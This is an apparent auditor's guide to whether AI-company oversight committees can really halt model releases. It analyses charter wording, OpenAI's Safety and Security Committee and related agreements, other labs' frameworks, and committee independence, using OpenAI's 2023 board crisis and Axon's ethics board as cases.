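The clause leaves the decision with management, which can give a recommendation "due regard" by reading it and then launching the system the same day. Because the committee can't make a binding decision, the clause doesn't need a rule for overriding one. "Release" may exclude customer previews and internal use, and "high-risk" is undefined, so management can probably define it. The clause also provides no way to halt a system below the published thresholds, no timetable for meetings and no higher source of authority.

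*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that most companies' published policies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development. Ten of the twelve companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they make go/no-go decisions, but none scored above 50% for a binding policy to halt development when safeguards fall short. This suggests that a company can describe its release procedure in some detail without committing to stop a release.

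A version that passes the test is much longer:

> Nobody may deploy a Tier 3 system without the Committee's prior written approval. Silence, a tied vote or the lack of a quorum does not count as approval. Deployment means letting anyone outside the development and testing team use a system. It includes internal use, customer previews, and any update that adds a capability or removes a safeguard. A system belongs to Tier 3 if it meets any criterion in Annex A or if the Committee places it there, and only the Committee may move a system to a lower tier. The Committee may refuse a deployment or order that any system in use be withdrawn, whether or not the system crosses a threshold in the company's safety framework. Any two members may call a meeting with 24 hours' notice. The chair may suspend a deployment immediately, and the suspension lasts until the Committee votes. Management must carry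 out the Committee's decisions. Only the Committee may lift a halt, after reviewing written evidence that the system is safe enough. Only the full board may override the Committee, by a recorded vote with written reasons. The board grants these powers by resolution, and only the board may amend them.

The second paragraph leaves out fixes that only reduce risk, so the committee can't delay them by failing to meet. The third paragraph would still be weak if Annex A's criteria were vague, but the committee could compensate by moving a system into Tier 3 itself. The board's override remains the largest weakness, and it is hard to remove because a board that creates a committee can ordinarily also change its powers.

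### Four hard cases

Some charters give the committee a power it shares with the full board. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), for instance, gave its safety committee, "along with the full board", authority to delay a release. Under such wording, the committee has the power to halt only if it can act without the board's agreement; otherwise the board alone holds that power and the committee can only escalate. The auditor should find out whether the release stays frozen between the committee's objection and the next board meeting, because that would be a temporary halt.

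A veto that lapses after ten days also counts as a power to halt, because management must obey it while it lasts. Its value depends on what people can do in that time. They can probably arrange an emergency board meeting, but if the Heron team needs three weeks to repeat its cyber tests, the company could release the model before anyone sees the results. The time limit matters little if the committee can renew the veto by voting again. If it can't, management only has to wait, and the auditor's report should describe the power as a delay of up to ten days.

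A committee that can delay a deployment but not refuse it may still be able to block it, depending on who decides when the delay ends. OpenAI's 2024 wording allowed a delay "until safety concerns are addressed". If the committee decides when they have been addressed, it can hold back a dangerous system indefinitely. If management decides, the committee gains only some time and a written record of its objection.

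The weakest arrangement of the four is a review that applies only when management labels a system high-risk. The committee may have an absolute veto over the systems it reviews, but management chooses those systems. The head of product could label Heron Tier 2 and release it without breaking any rule. The committee therefore cannot dependably halt high-risk deployments. It would be able to if the label depended on measurable facts or if the committee could change it.

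### From the charter to the power

A company might argue that its charter grants the committee the power to halt, so the committee can halt a high-risk release. Written out in full, the argument needs six premises:

1. The charter in force gives the committee the power to halt high-risk deployments.
2. Whoever adopted the charter had the authority to grant that power, and no higher document takes it away.
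3. The committee learns of each high-risk deployment in time to act.
4. Enough members are able and willing to vote against it.
5. Management and staff carry out the committee's decision.
6. The company has the technical means to stop the system.

The charter can establish only the first premise. The second depends on the bylaws, board resolutions and contracts. The charter can make the third more likely to be true by requiring management to notify the committee, but the auditor still has to check that management sent the notices.

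A clear right to act doesn't guarantee that people will use it. Perez describes a case in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where riders passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes. Anyone could have pressed the marked stop button, but nobody stopped the escalator until a transit employee did. The man died ten days later. Committee members face different pressures, including the risk of angering the people who appointed them, but they too can fail to use a power they have.

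The sixth premise concerns technical control, which Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish from the institutional authority to use it. Technical limits can narrow the choices available to a decision-maker. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A committee that wanted to block one dangerous use could likewise have to choose between halting the whole deployment and letting that use continue.

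Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm, and found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 that remained in the analysis. Where someone could have stopped the system but didn't, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical capacity for physical harms and for AI agents. Reported incidents are not a representative sample, and the study was not about committees in particular, but it suggests that a better charter could help more with a biased scoring tool than with an agent that nobody knows how to shut down.

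The power to halt matters most when management badly wants to launch a system and the committee objects. The company could argue that the requirement above is too demanding, because staff in a well-run organisation normally send systems for review and obey the committee's decision. That is a fair assumption for routine releases, but cooperation on those is weak evidence of what would happen in a dispute.

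An auditor should still check the first two premises before the others, because they are the easiest to disprove. If neither the charter nor any other governing document obliges management to obey the committee, the committee has no power to halt, and the auditor can reject the company's claim without examining any releases. This is true even if members might stop a release by threatening to resign in protest or make their objections public.

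## Who can stop a release at the leading AI companies, according to their own documents

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model, and a committee of the controlling nonprofit's board can halt the release. The public record on this committee is unusually detailed because the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured promises about it before letting the company restructure. The documents are not fully consistent about how far the committee's power goes. At Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta, policies from 2025 left the decision with executives or internal councils.

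### How OpenAI's committee gained its power

OpenAI's board created the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024. As OpenAI (2024) described it, the committee could only advise, by making recommendations to the full board, with the first set due in 90 days. Four directors led it, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Six of the nine original members were Altman and five senior technical staff who worked for him, including the heads of security and of preparedness, the team that assesses catastrophic risks.

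Four months later, OpenAI's board turned the committee into an independent oversight committee. Altman and the staff members left. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and three other directors served with him. Company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The committee also gained the authority to delay a release, though OpenAI said the committee would exercise it along with the full board.

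OpenAI's next description, in *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025), gave the committee "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved" and didn't mention the board. The committee could act alone under this wording, but might need the board's agreement under the earlier one.

Neither text is the committee's charter. The nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers on 15 September 2024 in a unanimous written consent, a resolution that every director signs instead of voting at a meeting. An auditor should ask for that document first.

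The committee's power to halt a release appeared in public in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, had reviewed OpenAI's plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. In a memorandum that OpenAI also signed, the California Attorney General (2025) recorded that the committee "has and will continue to have" the power to order steps that reduce a risk, and that these can go as far as stopping a model's release. The Delaware Department of Justice published almost the same words a day later.

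The phrase "has and will continue to have" implies that the power was not new. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter also described the agreements as largely confirming what the committee could already do. If he is right, OpenAI's earlier announcements understated the committee's power, and that power should appear in the 2024 consent.

But Kolter also told O'Brien that the committee can "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Management can turn down a request. The signed memorandum is better evidence of the committee's legal power than an offhand phrase in an interview. Still, "request" is an odd word for the chair to choose, and an auditor should ask him what happens after the committee makes one.

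### What the memorandum guarantees

The California memorandum places the committee in the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives whatever the directors receive. On safety and security matters, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

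The memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. If this right covers individual releases, the committee has a power of approval as well as a veto.

It is unclear whether the committee's authority covers individual releases. The same paragraph describes its job as overseeing "safety and security processes and practices" in the development and deployment of models. OpenAI could argue that the committee approves only the testing procedure, and that any model that passes can be released without a separate vote. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, interprets the role more broadly, with the nonprofit approving safety and security decisions themselves. The contract presumably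 settles the matter. OpenAI must give the contract and any material amendments to the California Attorney General, but the memorandum does not reproduce the contract's terms.

Even on the narrow reading, the committee keeps its separate authority to halt a release. So it has at least a veto, on paper.

The memorandum doesn't identify anyone who can override a halt. The committee's powers come from a resolution of the nonprofit's board, so that board can probably take them back, but it would have to give the California Attorney General advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The memorandum sets no minimum period for this notice, although it requires 21 days for some other changes, such as a change of control of the company. A bigger gap is that if the board overruled the committee once, on one model, it could argue that the committee's authority was unchanged and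 that it owed no notice.

The power to override a halt matters more when the same people sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* reported that the two boards were identical at the time of the restructuring except for Kolter. Page Hedley, a former employee who helped organise opposition to the plan, argued there that this overlap undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors. Likewise, if the company appealed to the nonprofit's board against a halt, it would be appealing mostly to its own directors.

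OpenAI promised to reduce the overlap within a year by having a second director, besides Kolter, serve only the nonprofit. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the nonprofit's board and the committee in September 2026, about seven weeks before the deadline (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). He meets the Delaware version of the promise if he stays off the company's board. The California version calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director", and Christiano was not a director when OpenAI signed it. Most auditors would probably accept the appointment as keeping the promise in substance, but they would have to say which version they had used.

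An outsider can enforce the memorandum, which gives it one advantage over an ordinary charter. The parties agreed to take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI can't terminate the agreement without the Attorney General's written consent.

It leaves out most of the procedure needed to decide close cases, including a quorum, a voting rule, a way to call an urgent meeting and conditions for lifting a halt. The 2024 consent may contain some of these.

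### The Safety Advisory Group and the chief executive

The committee sits above a separate release process that OpenAI's managers run. The main staff body in that process is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI set up in December 2023 in the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. According to OpenAI's February 2025 summary of that version, the company could deploy a model only if its risk score with safeguards in place was "medium" or lower.

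The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, replaced the score with a judgement about whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A release that falls under it goes through these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests of the model's dangerous capabilities and send the group a Capabilities Report.
2. The group decides whether the model has crossed a capability threshold, or asks for deeper testing. The thresholds are "High" and "Critical".
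3. For a model over a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report, which covers the planned protections and the risk that would remain.
4. The group recommends deployment, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards insufficient and recommends changes.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the go/no-go decision and may accept the remaining risk.
6. The Safety and Security Committee can review the decision and demand reports. "Where necessary", the board may reverse it.

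OpenAI's advisory group cannot hold up a release. The company's leadership can decide without it, and the framework states that the group has no ability to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes the group's final decisions when needed.

The group does have the final say when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. If it rules that the framework doesn't apply, the model skips the whole review. An auditor should ask for every ruling on coverage and read the ones that went in the product team's favour.

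Steps 4 and 5 can also conflict. The framework states that a system with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before deployment and makes the advisory group responsible for assessing them, but it gives all final decisions to the chief executive. If the group finds the safeguards insufficient and the chief executive disagrees and launches, auditors could reach different conclusions. One could report a breach because the responsible body found the condition unmet, while another could report compliance because the framework lets the chief executive reject a recommendation. The second reading seems closer to the text, and it makes the condition much weaker than "must have" suggests.

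### Where OpenAI's documents disagree

The *Preparedness Framework* and the California memorandum describe the same committee's powers differently. Under the framework, the committee has "visibility into processes" and can review decisions, but the board has the power to reverse them. Under the memorandum, signed six months later, the committee itself can halt a release.

A lawyer could reconcile the framework with the memorandum by reading the framework as the normal procedure and the memorandum as a reserve power. But a release manager who learned the job from the framework would reasonably believe that the chief executive's approval was enough. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, reported that the committee makes the final decision on whether OpenAI releases new models, which is more authority than either the framework or the narrow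 reading of the memorandum gives it.

These accounts differ on what happens if the committee never replies. The release goes ahead under the framework but waits under the broad reading of the approval right. An auditor can find out which is true by checking whether any step on a recent model's release checklist was blocked until the committee answered.

The restructuring also made it unclear which board can reverse a decision under OpenAI's framework. OpenAI wrote the framework when "the Board" could only mean one board, but there are now two, the nonprofit's and the company's. The power presumably belongs to the nonprofit's board, since the committee is part of that board. If the company's directors also claimed that power, they might try to use it to reverse a halt.

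### What changed at OpenAI in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second safety framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to meet California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach. Under the new framework, OpenAI does not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further measures sufficiently reduce that risk. For details on who decides, it refers readers to the part of the *Preparedness Framework* that puts the chief executive in charge.

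The new framework gives the Safety and Security Committee a very small role. OpenAI will present material updates of the framework to it "for oversight". This looks weaker than the role OpenAI planned in September 2024, when the committee was to approve an integrated safety and security framework, although that may have been a different document. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI's subsidiary OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees systemic risk. An auditor could therefore complete a check of compliance with the Code without reading the minutes of the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release.

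OpenAI would probably not violate SB 53 by launching a model without asking the committee, because its new framework does not promise to get the committee's approval for releases. But it might well violate its agreement with the California Attorney General, which an auditor who checked only for compliance with SB 53 would miss.

After the Hugging Face breach in July, and with early signs that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained the pause. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the large run had restarted on 28 August and that the company had also delayed parts of Astra's release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and summarized its tests and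 safeguards in *Safety overview* (2026).

These three announcements use "we" and don't identify who ordered the pause, who ended it or who approved the launch. They are decent evidence that OpenAI has the technical means to stop and is sometimes willing to, but not that the committee can make it stop, because the chief executive could have made all of these decisions.

The August announcement contains one precise rule for staff. If OpenAI's monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If those teams can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule has a trigger, a deadline and a default of stopping, which is more than OpenAI's public documents provide for releases. But it applies to training, testing and other internal runs, and the announcement doesn't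 specify who may restart the work.

The steps listed above come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the rules on who decides may change soon.

The staff who prepare the reports may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute over a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI says the team still exists. Under the original framework, that team compiled the evidence for the Safety Advisory Group. The dispute is hard to settle from outside, but an auditor could start by checking who wrote Astra's Capabilities Report.

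OpenAI also has bodies with less power than their names suggest. Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI*, reported plans for a Frontier Risk Council, an advisory group of outside cybersecurity specialists. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three dismissed safety employees, addressed their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a Mission Advisory Council, as bodies that "hold oversight responsibility for safety". Of these three bodies, only the Safety and Security Committee has a documented power to halt a release.

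### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

The safety frameworks that these five companies published in 2025 show how each assigned the decision at that time. Developers revise such policies often, so the 2025 texts can't establish who decides in December 2026, but an auditor can use them to work out what to look for in the current versions.

**Anthropic.** The company's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025 gave the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. They determined whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and settled questions about its deployment. Before going ahead with a model they had judged to be below the next threshold, they had to share the decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects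 some of the company's directors.

This notice lets the board step in, as it can with any decision by executives, but does not give it a power of approval. The Trust's influence was even less direct because it worked through the choice of directors. An auditor should check whether the current policy and Anthropic's 2026 securities filing describe the same roles for the board and the Trust. The filing deserves particular weight because investors can sue over material misstatements in it.

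**Google DeepMind.** The Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 came closest to granting a true power of approval. Once a model reached one of the framework's critical capability levels, Google could make it generally available only after an "appropriate" governance body found the safety case adequate. The framework gave several internal councils as examples, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council.

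The weak points were the choice of council and the term "general availability". If management picks the council for each model, it can pick the friendliest one. A preview for selected customers may not count as general availability, and Heron reached its forty customers this way.

**Microsoft.** Under the Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025, staff sent a recommendation on each high-risk model to the executive officers responsible for AI governance, and those officers or their delegates made the final decision. Because delegates could decide, an auditor should find out who signed in practice and how senior that person was. The auditor should also find out whether the joint safety board that Microsoft once ran with OpenAI still has any role.

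Meta's 2025 Frontier AI Framework let a leadership team approve a model, ask for more testing or require further safeguards. In effect, this gave management the power to halt a release. The auditor needs to know who was on the team, and especially whether it included the executive in charge of the product.

**xAI's** Risk Management Framework of August 2025 set out a plan to appoint "risk owners", each responsible for reducing particular risks. That responsibility may not include authority over releases. A risk owner for biological threats, for example, could improve filters but have no say in the launch date. Auditors would first need to check whether xAI's current rules let risk owners veto a release.

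Under the Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta policies, only executives or other staff could stop a release. Google DeepMind's councils were also internal bodies. Such policies can still be useful, since executives do sometimes hold back their own products. But a company with such a policy can't claim that its oversight committee has the power to halt a release unless another document grants that power.

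### Grading the published frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study, allows a rough comparison across the industry. It scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave supporting quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave companies low scores overall, ranging from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. So the low scores can't be due only to standards that no company could meet.

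The governance criteria cover decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, board oversight, risk culture and transparency. The median governance score was 20%, but a company that copied its best peers would score 75%, the widest gap of the study's four areas. The researchers suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries more easily than methods for measuring AI risk. This is plausible, since a company can write a veto into its charter without new scientific research.

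Most companies described how they make go/no-go decisions, but the researchers found it unclear who held the final decision or veto rights. Scores on other governance measures were also low, with a median of 0% for having a dedicated executive risk officer. Anthropic scored 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer or a similar post, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning a related role without much detail. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal audit.

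The researchers acknowledge that a company may not do what it has committed to in its documents. They also note that they graded whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that another team might have scored the same sentence differently.

The study's scores are also limited because it graded safety frameworks, and a company may write its strongest rule elsewhere. For example, the OpenAI committee's power to halt releases appears in an agreement with a state attorney general, while the *Preparedness Framework* lets it only review them. Someone who read only the framework would conclude that the committee can't stop anything. A polished framework can also score well at a company whose bylaws give the committee no authority. Auditors can best use the scores to decide which documents to ask for.

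### The decision-makers compared

The table lists bodies by what the documents let them do. For the five companies other than OpenAI, it reflects the 2025 policies, and the last column contains questions about the current policies.

| Company | May halt a release | Advises the person who may halt, or only receives notice | Not stated, or still to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee; chief executive or delegate; the board, by reversing a decision | Safety Advisory Group | Not stated in the memorandum or framework: who can override the committee, its voting rules, how a halt ends |
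| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust receive notice | To check: whether the board or the Trust must now approve any release |
| Google DeepMind | The "appropriate" internal council, for models at a critical capability level | Staff who prepare the safety case | To check: who picks the council, and whether previews need approval |
| Microsoft | Executive officers for AI governance, or their delegates | Staff who prepare the recommendation | To check: who signs in practice |
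| Meta | A leadership team | Reviewers from research, product and other teams | To check: who belongs to the team |
| xAI | To check | Risk owners reduce particular risks | To check: who decides on a release, and whether risk owners have a veto |

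## Independence: whether members can use the power against management

Even under a strong charter, members may be unable to use their power to halt a deployment because they owe their seats to the chief executive, know only what management tells them, or expect staff to side with management in a dispute.

OpenAI's board had very strong formal power in 2023, but its decision lasted less than a week. Axon paused a project in 2022 when most members of its AI ethics board resigned, even though the board had no formal power.

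### Six checks on independence

The auditor first checks who appoints the members and who can remove them. Axon chose the first members of its ethics board, who then suggested and ratified others, according to the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019). Schuett and colleagues suggest that a special committee should often pick the first members, because a bad first choice can cause the whole body to fail, and that members should then choose their own successors. They would allow removal only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never because of how a member decided a case. The auditor should also check how terms are renewed, because if management renews them every year, it can drop a difficult member without dismissing them.

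Overlap between the committee and management matters most when a vote is close. Suppose three of the seven members of the committee reviewing Heron's release report to the chief executive, and any decision takes four votes. If the committee must approve releases, management needs only one more vote to release Heron. If the committee has only a veto, all four of the other members must attend and vote to block the release. Counting only current employees can understate the overlap, since an executive who recently left or the owner of a supplier may be just as reluctant to vote no.

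The auditor should next check members' pay and shareholdings. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each of two full meetings, so at most $15,000 plus travel. Few can have depended on that. Members of Meta's Oversight Board reportedly earn six-figure sums, which is reasonable for serious work but harder to give up. Shares are a bigger worry than fees, because a member whose options would jump in value after a successful launch stands to gain by approving it. The auditor should also ask whether any member's bonus depends on a release date.

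A committee without its own staff and budget relies on management to write its agenda and summarise its papers. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, drafted agendas for Axon's board and reviewed Axon's materials before meetings. Axon contributed $20,000 towards the cost. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company can use direct funding as leverage, and prefer an arrangement like Meta's, in which the company funds a trust several years in advance. Staffing is an open question for OpenAI's present committee. One critic told O'Brien that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire staff.

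Then the auditor checks whether members can see raw test results. In the Heron case, this means the model's actual outputs in the cyber tests, including the failed runs, rather than a slide with a pass mark. A company can withhold information, delay it or bury it in a long document, so Schuett and colleagues advise members to combine several sources and cross-check them. Members also need time to discuss what they receive. Axon's board reported in 2019 that it had received everything it asked for. But Axon's presentations had used up much of the board's early meetings, and members once learned about a product shortly before the meeting where they were to discuss it.

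The last check is whether the committee can consult and pay outside experts without management's permission. It might want a law firm to interpret a regulation or an academic team to attack the model. Confidentiality agreements have to allow this. Schuett and colleagues point out that the company may already use the same experts, in which case the second opinion adds little.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

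OpenAI's board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and nobody inside the organisation could legally overrule it. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying it had lost confidence in his ability to lead.

Much of what outsiders know about why OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman comes from testimony in 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors, attributed the decision to a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, and that the pattern included Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Altman told the court "I was not trying to deceive the board" and spoke of misunderstandings, according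 to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whose account is right.

The directors seem to have been badly informed. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial, reported that Toner testified she learned about ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being told little. If that is accurate, the board had no chance to consider OpenAI's best-known release beforehand, whatever its legal powers.

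Altman returned five days after his dismissal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Most OpenAI employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, unless the directors resigned. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that his company had prepared plans to hire Altman and other OpenAI staff if necessary, though he denied demanding Altman's return, ABC7 News reported.

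Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted for the dismissal, then lost their seats. Fortune (2026) described them as ousted, while The Mendocino Voice (2026) wrote that two independent directors had resigned. An auditor would have to find out whether they were forced out, since a resignation under pressure amounts to a removal.

An auditor who read OpenAI's governing documents on 16 November 2023 would have correctly concluded that the board could dismiss the chief executive without anyone's permission. The board did dismiss Altman, but the auditor would have missed how far the decision depended on people with no vote. The staff could leave, and Microsoft was ready to hire them.

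Dismissing a popular chief executive put the whole company in doubt. Holding back a model for three weeks would affect the staff much less, so the case is weak evidence that a halt would collapse in the same way. It still weakens any board's power to halt a release, because dismissal is the main penalty for an executive who ignores the board, and an executive who expects to be back within a week has less reason to obey.

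### Axon's ethics board in 2022

Axon set up its AI ethics board in 2018 to advise on new police technology, "not to formally approve particular products", as the board put it. Axon sometimes followed the advice. According to the Policing Project's *Axon AI ethics Board*, the company agreed after the board's first report not to develop face matching products, given the state of the technology.

In 2021, Axon told the board about ION, a Taser that police could mount on a drone or robot. According to *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023), an account by former members and Policing Project staff, the board spent more than a year on the idea. It considered only a small pilot, in which police would use the drone where it would be dangerous for an officer to approach a person. The board designed safeguards for the pilot, including a lock that would stop the Taser firing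 until a supervisor confirmed that the use of force was allowed. It then voted eight to four against going ahead, even if Axon adopted every safeguard. The minority thought the pilot could save some of the thousand or more people whom US police shoot dead each year. The majority doubted that police forces would keep to the rules.

On 24 May 2022, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June, less than three weeks after the vote, Axon announced that it was developing Taser-armed drones to stop mass shootings, including in schools. The board had never evaluated that use. Axon told the members shortly before going public, and they objected strongly. In The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023), Barry Friedman, the board's chair, recalled that he "begged" Rick Smith, Axon's chief executive, "not to go public" without consulting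 the board. Axon's announcement, which Police Magazine carried, acknowledged that most of the board had voted against proceeding.

Nine of the twelve members resigned. (Schuett and colleagues give the total as eleven, the board's size in 2019.) One of them told Reuters on Sunday 5 June, and Axon paused the project the same day, according to the Reuters story in Rappler. The nine published their statement on Monday. Smith attributed the pause to "feedback", and in June 2026 the digital rights group EFF credited a large national backlash. The resignations were probably an important part of that pressure, but the public record doesn't show whether they would have been enough by themselves.

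#### What the charter would have shown

The closest thing the board had to a charter was a set of operating principles, written as promises from Axon. An auditor who read them in May 2022 would have correctly concluded that the board could not stop anything, but might have been somewhat reassured by the promise to consult it.

That promise is harder to apply than the members' account suggests. The version published in 2019 committed Axon to discussing ethically sensitive products with the board "before launching" them, and Axon could argue that it had announced a plan and launched nothing. But Axon also promised that the board could discuss the pros and cons "when considering" a new technology with substantial ethical risks. Friedman and colleagues concede that the board had briefly discussed school shootings as a possible use. That discussion was far shorter than the year the board gave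 to the police pilot, so the members' claim of a broken promise seems to merit a finding, subject to checking which version was in force in 2022.

The principles also gave no indication of the members' real leverage, which was the embarrassment they could cause by resigning. This leverage was limited because they could use it only once and their confidentiality agreements covered products still in development. They were free to explain why they were resigning because Axon had publicly announced the drone. If Axon had built it in secret, they could have resigned but could not have told anyone about it.

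A pause is also weaker than a halt. In 2023, Axon told The Markup that it had no product for sale but was still exploring the concept in its research pipeline. By then, a new Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, led by an Axon executive vice president, had replaced the old board. Axon's website carried neither the council's operating principles nor any reports from it.

### Whether binding decisions would have helped

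Schuett and colleagues argue that a body whose decisions legally bind the company is likely to reduce risk more than an advisory one, and is a more credible commitment. They expect most companies to refuse such an arrangement because it would bind them. They also note that an outside body with a contract can't force the company to obey. The worst legal consequence of disobeying is liability for breach of contract, so a company that expects a model to earn billions might choose to disobey and pay the damages.

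When a committee's decisions aren't binding, members can still put pressure on management by publishing their objections or resigning. Employees can also threaten to leave, and shareholders can intervene. Axon faced several of these pressures, and a foundation that owned shares also put forward a proposal to stop the drone project.

A binding vote would have helped Axon's board a good deal if the contract had covered new uses and public announcements as well as the pilot. It would have done little for OpenAI's directors, because their decision was already binding and they lacked the support of the people it affected. Staff support is therefore worth auditing, although a charter cannot grant it. An auditor could ask senior engineers in private whether they would carry out a halt that the chief executive opposed.

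Schuett and colleagues base their advice on careful reasoning from a handful of examples. They did not measure which designs reduce harm, so an auditor should not mark a committee down merely for departing from that advice.

### Insiders and outsiders

The argument for insiders is that they know more and can act sooner. Someone who works with a model every day can tell when a test was too easy and can ask the person who ran it. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence about Altman for OpenAI's directors. A part-time outside director could hardly have done that. Outsiders can also be slow. Axon's board normally held two full meetings a year, and it spent more than a year on one proposal.

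A committee can get most of these benefits without giving insiders a vote. At Axon, executives and technical staff attended the meetings and answered questions, but the outside members decided what to recommend. Smith attended regularly, though, and members may speak more freely if management leaves the room for part of the meeting. Outside members are slow mostly because they work limited hours, which a company can fix by paying them for more of their time. Insiders also have more to lose by opposing management. Sutskever later said that he regretted his part in the dismissal, and although he may have had several reasons, most employees probably noticed how the episode ended.

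Outside members can refuse management without risking their jobs. The nine who resigned from Axon's AI ethics board had careers elsewhere, at universities, advocacy groups and, in one case, OpenAI. An Axon engineer who resigned in protest would have lost a salary.

But being free to leave is different from being able to stop a release, and outsiders who resign may be replaced by people who object less. Smith called it "unfortunate" that the members had withdrawn before Axon could address their technical questions, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He had a point about the drawbacks of leaving, but he had just gone ahead without the members. Outsiders also can't stop a release they don't know about, as Toner's testimony about ChatGPT illustrates.

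A committee with the power to halt deployments would probably work better with a majority of outside voting members and insiders who are required to supply information, because a charter can give outsiders access to test results but can do little to protect an employee's career.

### Documents that would settle each check

The auditor can test most aspects of members' independence from documents such as the conflict register, where members declare their financial interests and ties to the company.

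| Check | Documents to request | Signs of weak independence |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment and removal | Appointment letters, renewal decisions, removal rules, resignation letters | A member's term ended soon after they opposed a release |
| Overlap with management | Conflict register, employment histories, organisation chart | Members who report to the chief executive can decide a vote |
| Pay and shareholdings | Fee agreements, share and option records, bonus terms | A member earns more if a system ships on time |
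| Staff and budget | Budget approvals, staff contracts | Management can cut the budget during a dispute |
| Raw test results | Members' information requests, dated replies, refusals, system access logs | Members received only summaries, or got the data after the vote |
| Outside experts | Engagement letters, invoices, confidentiality agreements, refused requests | Management chose the expert or blocked the payment |

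The date of the evidence matters in all of these. A conflict register that the company updated last week doesn't establish what a member owned when Heron came to a vote, so the auditor should ask for the version from that day.

An empty list of refused requests may mean that management supplied everything the members asked for, or that the members never asked. The auditor should therefore read the requests. If the committee approved a dozen high-risk releases and never asked for a result that management had not already offered, its members probably weren't testing what management told them.

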